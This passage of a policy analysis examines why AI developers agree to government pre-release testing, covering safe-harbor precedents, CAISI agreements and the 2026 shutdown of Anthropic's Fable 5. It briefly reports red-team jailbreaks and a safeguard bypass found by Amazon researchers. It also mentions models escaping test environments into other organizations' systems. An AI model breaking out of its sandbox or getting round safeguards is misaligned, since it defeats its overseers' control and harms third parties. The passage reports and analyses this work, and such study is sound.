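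*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that authorities had discovered breaking environmental laws. Because every company in the comparison group had been caught, the group probably included many that were heavily inspected. That would make it harder to see whether inspections prompt disclosure among companies in general. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that firms mostly disclosed reporting violations. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

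Disclosure also brought a reward that the Audit Policy didn't promise. *Should you turn yourself in?* found that facilities that came forward were less likely to be inspected later, and that those with poor records benefited most. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that disclosed. Those firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. A regulator can thus lower p1 without promising to, though firms can't count on this until they have seen it happen for a while.

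### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that sold security products worried that a single failure, such as a scanner missing a bomb, could ruin them with lawsuits for billions of dollars. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002. The act resembles AI review more closely than the confession programs do, because a firm submits its product to the government before anything has gone wrong.

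The Department of Homeland Security evaluates the product and can grant two levels of protection. A designation caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also bars punitive damages and requires victims to sue in federal court. A certification follows a closer review of whether the product is safe and works as intended. It adds a presumption that the seller can use a defense normally available to government contractors. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information.

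Suppose an attack causes $2 billion in harm and the department required the seller to carry $50 million in insurance. The act reduces the seller's exposure from $2 billion to $50 million, which its insurer pays. In the participation condition, this lowers L, the cost of intervention, but does not change the probability of intervention.

A designation generally lasts five to eight years, but a significant change to the product can end it early. That rule about changes would be awkward for AI developers, who update their models every few months. The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident was an act of terrorism, and no Secretary did so in the law's first 20 years.

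In 2017, a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the site, went to court in 2018 to argue that the SAFETY Act barred the victims' claims because the festival's security contractor held a certification. The Department of Homeland Security had not found that the shooting was an act of terrorism, and MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

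The department made its first awards in 2004 and simplified the application process in 2006. By around 2020 it had approved roughly 1,000 products and services, or about 60 a year, including the National Football League's stadium security guidelines. That figure excludes applicants that failed or gave up. It shows steady demand for the liability protection, but not what share of the industry the protection attracted, because no one knows how many sellers could have applied. Some sellers may also have applied for marketing reasons, since they can tell customers that the department has approved their product.

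### Sharing data on cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered broad protection to companies that pass on technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server. Congress wanted companies to share this information with the government and one another (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's main protections for companies that share data about cyber threats. The act limits their liability for sharing, exempts the data from public-records requests, and preserves their legal privileges. It also bars regulators from using the data to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities. To qualify, a company must follow the act's rules, which include removing personal information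 that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

The government's main channel for this data is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA has run since 2016. The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. An "indicator" is a single item of threat data. The totals also include a few defensive measures.

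| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

The legal protections were in force for the whole period, so they can't explain why participation rose and then fell by almost two-thirds. The service itself probably mattered more. An audit by DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. In a later audit, reported by The Record, the inspector general partly blamed the fall on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data. A safe harbor reduces the legal risk of taking part, but a company has little reason to join if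 it gets little in return.

The volume of data depended on very few participants, so it could change sharply even when the number of members barely changed. It collapsed in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 after a private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

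Participants that spoke to the inspector general said they found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 that the auditors approached gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. Companies that left may still share data through industry groups or directly with each other, which the act also protects. The figures therefore show that protection failed to keep companies in a government program, but they are weaker evidence of how much companies share overall.

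The protections have become unreliable. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law firm warned that short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan around the law. Another stopgap bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

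Business groups want a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law attached to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their campaign suggests that they value the protection even though relatively few organizations use the automated service. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech.

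### Proposals for AI developers

Several AI bills and laws offer protection to developers who voluntarily take certain steps. The steps vary and include publishing documents, following a risk standard and passing a private audit.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the specification that guides the model's behavior and a model card, which describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it. The developer would also have to keep these documents up to date, including by disclosing newly discovered failures within 30 days. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It would bind courts and injured clients, though clients could still sue the professional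 for malpractice.

The bill would give developers a reason to publish more, but not to submit a model to CAISI, because testing is not a condition of the safe harbor. The safe harbor also wouldn't cover the harms that CAISI looks for, such as an AI-assisted attack on a company's computers, because it applies only to harm suffered by clients of professionals who used the model.

The early 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have let developers use a private body's certification of an AI model as a defense if someone later sued over an injury or property damage. The state's attorney general would have approved the certifying bodies. These bodies would have competed for developers' business, which might have made review faster and cheaper but would also have tempted them to be lenient.

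Texas already has a safe harbor in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act gives developers a defense if they discover their own violations through testing, including deliberate attacks on their systems. Substantial compliance with NIST's risk-management framework for generative AI can also help them. The defense binds the state in cases under that act but doesn't bind federal officials. The act bans only a few practices, such as building AI intended to incite self-harm, and the protection is worth very little to most careful developers because they don't expect to face a case under it.

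Another California law, SB 53, lets a state agency recognize a federal standard for reporting serious safety incidents as equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with that part of state law, but breaking the federal standard becomes a state violation. This mainly saves the developer from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. (Signing the European Union's code of practice likewise gives a developer an easier way to show compliance.)

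A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further. It would have shielded developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophes, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. The bill would probably have changed the biggest developers' behavior very little, because it offered a very large reduction in L for paperwork they mostly produce already.

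Other proposals would protect outside evaluators, who may otherwise risk legal action for probing a company's model without permission. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) supported safe harbors for these evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such protection to depend on auditors following established good practice, and don't want it to leave a gap where nobody is liable. They also suggest other ways to encourage developers to accept audits, such as making audits a condition of government contracts. These measures would increase outside scrutiny without relieving developers of any responsibility.

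### Would a safe harbor protect careless developers?

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, and limiting liability can weaken that reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer could spend $30m on safeguards that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. If it had to pay for the whole accident, the safeguards would save it $50m on average, so it would buy them. If a law capped its liability at $200m, the safeguards would save it only $10m on average, so it wouldn't buy them.

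Penalty discounts for self-reporting can have a similar effect. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that when the law is already a weak deterrent, these discounts can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable. A company that expects to pay less if things go wrong may take more risks from the start.

Firms can also use a discount strategically. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models companies that fix the prices of several products. Under some leniency rules, a company may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a less valuable product and confess to it to make convictions less likely in the more valuable ones. An AI developer might similarly volunteer a harmless model for review to earn goodwill for a riskier one.

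Supporters of safe harbors reply that the protection can be limited to developers that take precautions. In the example above, suppose the $200m cap applies only to developers that buy the safeguards. A developer that buys them expects to pay $40m in total (the $30m price plus 5% of $200m), while one that doesn't expects to pay $100m. This gives developers a stronger reason to buy the safeguards than full liability does. But it works only for safeguards that someone can specify in advance and check. A developer with the cap would still have too little reason to look for dangers those safeguards don't cover.

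The best evidence on how far protection should go comes from American states that passed environmental audit laws. Some gave firms a privilege that kept internal audits out of court, and others gave immunity from penalties, with varying limits. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Broader immunity increased pollution and led to more government inspections. States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain some of this, but the pattern supports both the objection and the reply.

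For AI, a privilege would stop anyone from using the results of a voluntary test as evidence against the developer, but people harmed by the model could still sue. The developer would lose less by learning about a fault, and would still pay damages if it left the fault in place and someone got hurt. The privilege would also make it harder for victims to win their cases, because the test results might be the only proof that the developer knew about the fault.

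## Why have AI developers agreed to review, and when have they held back?

Five large developers had agreed to CAISI's tests by May 2026, even though CAISI offers them no safe harbor. They must have had other reasons, which companies seldom state. The timing of each agreement and what the holdouts did instead are better evidence of those reasons than the press releases.

### Who signed and who waited

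OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and no other company announced one for 20 months. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), relaying a New York Times story of 23 June, describes Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. The administration had asked Meta in confidential emails for its models. Meta replied publicly that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon, but it didn't say which details were delaying an agreement. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) called the talks with the Commerce Department tense. Neither side had announced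 an agreement by early December.

Meta had already released a model, Muse Spark, in April, the clearest case of a leading American developer releasing a new model without a CAISI agreement. Meta did run its own safety tests. *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (UMIACS, 2026) reports that Meta's scientists used PropensityBench, a framework from a University of Maryland-led team, to see how the model behaved under simulated operational pressure. An academic test is more credible than one a company designs for itself, but Meta still ran the test and decided what to do about the results.

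Amazon's position is less clear. NIST's announcements don't mention Amazon, yet the Times's sources counted Meta as the only major holdout. Either the sources didn't consider Amazon a major developer, or Amazon has an unannounced agreement.

Other models may also have skipped review. Google, Microsoft and xAI released models during the 20 months before they signed. CAISI hasn't named most of the models it has tested, so outsiders can't list the ones it hasn't tested.

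### Britain's trouble getting early access

The British institute met resistance first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and several governments agreed that governments should help test models before release. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In the participation condition, these questions concern D, the cost of delay, and p1, the chance of intervention after review.

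In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the prospect of having to satisfy different testers in every country.

Anthropic agreed to government testing within months. It let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and signed an agreement with the American institute in August. So Clark's doubts seem to have been more about logistics than principle. The two governments also addressed part of Clegg's complaint by testing some models together, including OpenAI's o1, though developers still have to deal with two teams in a joint test.

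The next dispute was about what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had called the March version "experimental" and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Companies there had agreed to explain publicly how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing their models. The signatories wanted Google to treat any public access as deployment and to say which government bodies had tested each model and when.

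Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the British institute and other outside testers had run safety checks on Gemini 2.5. But that reply is consistent with testing that began in April, which would not have given the institute early access. The label "experimental" also matters, because a developer that can decide a model hasn't launched while millions of people are using it can promise review before launch without delaying its release.

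### What government testers can offer

When Anthropic signed in 2024, Clark said that the agreement drew on the American institute's "wide expertise" (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). Companies routinely praise their partners, so it helps to look at what the testers found.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the best-documented example. Its testers found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites where that user had logged in. According to OpenAI, the testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they kept working and found a way past those protections.

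A private security firm might have found these flaws too. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI already used selected outside testers, so the findings alone don't explain why it needed a government. Nuclear weapons are a clearer example of that need, because a company can't lawfully hire someone to check its model against classified weapons designs. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, to tell dangerous nuclear questions from innocent ones. In early tests the classifier was right about 96% of the time. This work was separate from the CAISI agreement, but it shows the kind of knowledge that only a government can supply.

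Review does benefit developers directly, and that is probably the main reason the early signers kept taking part. But it doesn't explain the 20-month gap. Google, Microsoft and xAI could have had access to the same expertise by signing in 2024 and didn't, although Google, at least, was getting some testing from Britain.

The value of this expertise also depends on who else sees the results. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer may be willing to show a weakness to engineers who will help fix it, but much less willing if the finding reaches political staff who are deciding how to treat the company. If firms come to expect that,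 p1 rises for all of them, even though the wording of their agreements stays the same.

### Contracts, rivals and reputation

Review was evidently not a condition of federal business in 2025, so the wish to sell to the government is a weak explanation for why developers agreed to it. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google and xAI had no announced agreement with CAISI at the time and signed about ten months later. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, cleared the way for them to use Meta's Llama models. Firms may still have hoped that cooperating would help them win later contracts, but there would be no record of that hope.

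Pressure from rivals explains little about the first 20 months. If customers or officials had treated a missing signature as bad news, Google and Microsoft would have had a reason to sign soon after OpenAI. The pressure grew once five companies had signed, because the administration could then single out Meta as the only holdout. The leak to the Times also made the private negotiation public. Meta answered that it hoped to sign soon, as one would expect if it didn't want to appear to be refusing. It announced nothing in the following five months, which suggests that it could tolerate the embarrassment. Meta may also have been free-riding on its rivals, whose cooperation gives Congress less reason to pass a law.

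A second reputational reason to take part is that doing so can limit blame after a disaster, and two supporters of voluntary testing based their case largely on this reason.

### The case for a short testing window

On the day of the May signings, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that developers might agree to let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. Dean Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British institute had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours.

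They proposed a scheme, requiring no new law, in which CAISI would test such a model and pass any serious warning to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, CISA could draw on an existing fund to help states, cities and companies find and fix weak points before the model came out.

Ball and Frazier argue mainly that a developer would agree to review to avoid blame. No company wants the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate." They imagined a developer releasing a model that is good at hacking days before the November elections. Losing candidates could blame the model for vote tampering, and the developer would struggle to rebut them if the model hadn't been tested beforehand.

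The invented figures used earlier illustrate roughly how strong this motive would have to be. In that example, the reduced risk of intervention was worth $45m to the developer, and review cost $5m for each day of delay plus $20m in preparation and exposure. If the whole testing window delays the launch, two weeks costs $90m, so the developer needs another $45m of benefit to break even. Three weeks costs $125m and needs another $80m. Suppose a scandal would cost the firm $1 billion and submitting makes one less likely by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $50m, which is enough to justify two weeks of testing but not three.

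Ball and Frazier made it a condition that CISA handle what it learned as carefully as it handles reports from private security researchers, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership." They also wanted CAISI to base its conclusions on publicly disclosed, objective evaluations. The order Trump signed four weeks later made the benchmark classified instead, and its two stages can hold a model back for much longer than three weeks.

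They argued that developers would accept testing partly to avoid a compulsory regime, but also that the President probably has no power to impose one. They quickly dismissed two emergency and communications statutes. They gave more attention to the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on AI testing. They concluded that the Act lets the government order goods and collect information about industry, but doesn't clearly let it compel a company to hand over a model. If developers had the same legal advice, the threat of a presidential mandate shouldn't have influenced them much.

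But the government can threaten developers with measures other than a mandate. Ball and Frazier's shortlist of powers left out export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models the following month. Congress can also create authority that the President lacks.

### Heading off compulsory rules

Developers have signed agreements when binding rules looked more likely. The first agreements were announced on 29 August 2024, the same week California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, saying it was important for this testing to happen at the national level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

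Anthropic fits this explanation less well. It had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it is unlikely to have signed its agreement to help defeat the bill. The agreements also didn't hold off state legislation for long, since California passed SB 53 the next year.

Axios noted that the May 2026 signings came one day after reports that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and pre-clearance of new models. Companies don't negotiate agreements about classified testing overnight, so those reports can't have caused the signings. But the companies' Washington staff may well have known what officials were discussing before the press did, so the prospect of executive action could still have influenced them. Mythos had also just changed expectations of what these models could do to a computer network, which would have made both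 the companies and the government keener on testing even without that threat. The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

The White House drafted a harsher version of its order, with a 90-day window, but abandoned it. In the invented example, a 90-day delay would cost the developer $450m and intervention would cost it $300m, so even a firm certain of intervention would do better to stay out. A 30-day delay would cost $150m, plus the $20m for preparation and exposure, so review would have to lower the chance of intervention by about 57 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is still a large reduction to require, unless much of the testing runs alongside the developer's own. Within days of the signing, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would comply with the final order. By early July, officials were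 negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

Congress was the other body that could make review mandatory. Proposals in 2026 included a draft Great American AI Act and a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and opponents blocked another AI bill on 29 September. As of early December, none of these efforts had led to a federal requirement to submit models for testing. Each failure makes the threat of a mandate a little less believable, which weakens the government's bargaining position with developers.

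### The accord of 29 September

The heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on the day that bill stalled. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

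The two-page accord concerns internal controls and audits. Under it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their abilities and behavior, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into systems without authorization. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

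None of these four layers involves a government tester, so a developer could meet all of them without ever showing a model to CAISI. Signing the accord also appears to be separate from working with CAISI, because Meta and Nvidia signed with no announced CAISI agreement, while Microsoft has an agreement but didn't sign.

The accord creates no legal requirements. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles", and Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

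The companies had reason to show the public that they were acting on safety. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. An accord about audits lets companies respond to public worry without handing unreleased models to government officials who might restrict them. If legislators accept audits as a substitute for government review, companies could lose one of their motives for submitting models to CAISI. But the accord could just as easily strengthen the case for a law if auditors keep finding problems.

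### How well companies kept an earlier promise

The 2026 accord followed eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the companies kept them.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. They searched each company's own published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

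The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which joined a year after the others, came last with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero there. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't be higher than 20.8%, so 17% is probably right.)

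Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their 2024 agreements with the American institute. There was no public evidence that the other 14 had kept this promise, which exposes their models to officials. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway because it helps sales.

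A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of them didn't require it to publish anything, and a firm with excellent security might sensibly say little about it. Some points also took no effort to earn, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the commitments themselves, which were vague and included no way to check whether companies followed them.

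The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspected that the early signers' ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. If the same is true of CAISI, its first volunteers were the companies that needed the least persuading, and their example is a poor guide to what will persuade the rest.

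### Signing when a law already applies

The European Union's AI Act put legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, with the European Commission's power to fine them due to start a year later. The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must find their own way to show it and can expect more questions.

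The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. It requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model reaches the market, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. It doesn't set up anything like CAISI's testing before release.

Most of the large American developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts of the Act and code would hurt innovation.

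The table puts these choices next to the American ones. The last column gives the scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | CAISI agreement announced | September 2026 accord | EU code of practice | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Signed | Signed | 83% |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Signed | Signed | 80% |
| Google | May 2026 | Signed | Signed | 77% |
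| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not among the six | Signed | 73% |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed | Safety chapter only | Made no commitments |
| Amazon | None | Not among the six | Signed | 67% |
| Meta | None | Signed | Refused | 67% |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code when none of them had announced an agreement with CAISI. European law bound them whether or not they signed, so signing added little burden and made compliance easier. CAISI can't offer the same benefit, because US law imposes no duty that its review could make easier to meet.

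Meta's decisions are also consistent with a preference for limiting how closely governments can examine its models. It signed the accord, which leaves the checking to the company, its auditors and its directors. It refused the European code and hadn't announced a deal with CAISI, either of which would give a government body a closer look at its models. Meta has explained only the European refusal, so the pattern may be a coincidence, but a company with that preference would want to know exactly what officials could do with what they found.

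## What happens to participation when the government intervenes after a review?

Anthropic gave the US government a preview of Fable 5, a leading AI model, and officials helped to test it. The company released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide, and the department lifted them on 30 June. Other developers might conclude that they need officials on their side before a launch, or that showing officials a model brings no protection.

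### What officials saw before the launch

Anthropic released two versions of one model on the same day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, but Anthropic's April release was an earlier Mythos model. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Government, 9 June 2026) calls Mythos 5 a new version, which supports Anthropic's date.

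In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company didn't say how many of those hours were the US government's or what the government's testers concluded.

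The British testers had made more progress than that summary suggests. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote that his colleagues had built a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies as reporting "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. This work must have started before the launch, so at least one government body already knew the safeguards could fail.

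A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the US government about the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials had reportedly told the company that this launch would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409. But the order was a week old, and the White House didn't finish the framework until 31 July, so officials had no agreed procedure for approving or rejecting the model.

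Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labeled it a "supply chain risk". They also quarreled over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on Washington Post reporting, describes how Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

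### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

After the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios.

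The accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models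 were revived* (2026), Amodei realized this and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government argued that Anthropic had released a dangerous product and then wouldn't deal with the danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that officials had acted "reluctantly", according to Business Recorder. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that senior officials called the controls a last resort and that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's response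 had destroyed trust.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that several could spot the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

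Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. Other specialists wrote to the administration saying that leading rival models had the same weakness. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't rule out that the same trick would have extracted more from Fable than from a weaker model.

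The government hasn't published evidence that settles the point. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He added that the evaluation was CAISI's job. CAISI is in the same department.

The two sides' accounts agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn on Friday, and that Anthropic thought the finding didn't justify that and kept it running until the letter came. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, one afternoon's disagreement after the launch led to the controls, despite weeks of cooperation before it.

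### How Anthropic got its models back

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke with Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over the weekend, and senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. The talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough.

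Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with the official's account, since testers can consider safeguards strong and still want stronger ones, but it makes the shutdown harder to explain as a response to weak safeguards.

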